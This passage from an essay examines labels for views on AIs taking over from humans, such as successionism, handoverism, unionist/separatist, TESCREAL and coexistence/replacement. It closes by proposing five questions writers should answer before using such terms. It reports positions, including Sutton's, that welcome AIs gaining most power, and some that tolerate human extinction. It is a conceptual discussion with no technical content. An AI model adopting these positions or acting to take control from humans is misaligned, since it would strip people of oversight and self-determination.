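The distinction between successionism and handoverism is the most useful of the recent alternatives to a single label. Parekh credits it to an October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander uses "successionists" for people who think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if it tramples on human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control might serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

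This separates people who care what happens to humans from people who don't, while Laine's category of control successionism groups them together. It also changes how many people count as successionists. Teslo doesn't think successionism is common but, as Parekh reports, estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism. That estimate is Teslo's impression after a few weeks in San Francisco. Laine would call many of the same people control successionists, so two critics could agree about who believes what and still disagree about whether successionism is rare.

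"Handoverism" has already begun to blur the difference between wanting a handover and expecting one, as "successionism" did. Gurley's post described people who think humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand over control. Teslo describes an AI company employee who said a handover was not his preferred outcome but saw no other option once people achieve superintelligence. He and Alexander would answer very differently if they were offered an alternative. The definition also needs to specify how much control is handed over, because, as Mowshowitz points out, people already give AIs some decisions when they let them write code.

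The commenter who thought successionism could preserve humanity proposed the terms "unionist" and "separatist". A unionist wants humans and AIs to reach some kind of balanced union, and a separatist wants to keep them apart. People might willingly apply one of these words to themselves, but the words are slanted too, since "union" sounds friendly and "separatist" suggests a violent militant. Critics such as Panickssery, who might allow her descendants to change gradually beyond recognition, also don't obviously want separation.

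The meaning of "unionist" also broadened within a few replies. The first commenter wanted humanity to survive. A "fellow Unionist" then argued for powerful AI because it would at least outlast whatever destroys us and might, as a bonus, be nice enough to preserve us. Most people would want to know how much a unionist values human survival, and these two disagree about that.

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined a much wider label, TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements, starting with transhumanism. Torres now uses it for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative, which is the usual problem with naming a whole milieu. The label may help a historian trace who read whom, but nobody can infer from it whether a given engineer would mind if humanity died out.

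Torres's own terms, "coexistence" and "replacement", are plainer and less derisive than any of these. They describe what happens to humans, the subject of the worst misunderstandings. But they don't cover who has control, since people could coexist with AIs as citizens or as pets.

### What a writer should specify

Nobody can make the other writers agree on a definition, but anyone who calls a person or an idea successionist can say whose definition they are using and answer five questions:

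1. Would AIs take over particular jobs, political control, or the whole world with no humans left in it?
2. If humans die out, how does it happen, and roughly when?
3. Does the person expect this, tolerate it or want it?
4. Whose consent do they think it needs, and what happens to people who refuse?
5. What would an AI have to be like before they would accept it?

Sutton expects AIs to gain most of the power at some unspecified time and welcomes this. He says the change should be voluntary, but sets no standard that the AIs must meet, and he has not made clear whether humans would survive. Barnett expects AIs to gain power through law and trade while humans live on, and welcomes it on that condition. Critics could attack both positions, but they would need different arguments for each.

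If the person hasn't answered one of these questions, the writer should say so instead of filling in what other successionists think. For Verdon, most of the answers are missing. When there isn't room for this much detail, a description usually works better than the label. For example, "Barnett, who wants AIs to have property rights" is short enough for a newspaper, and readers can understand it without looking anything up.
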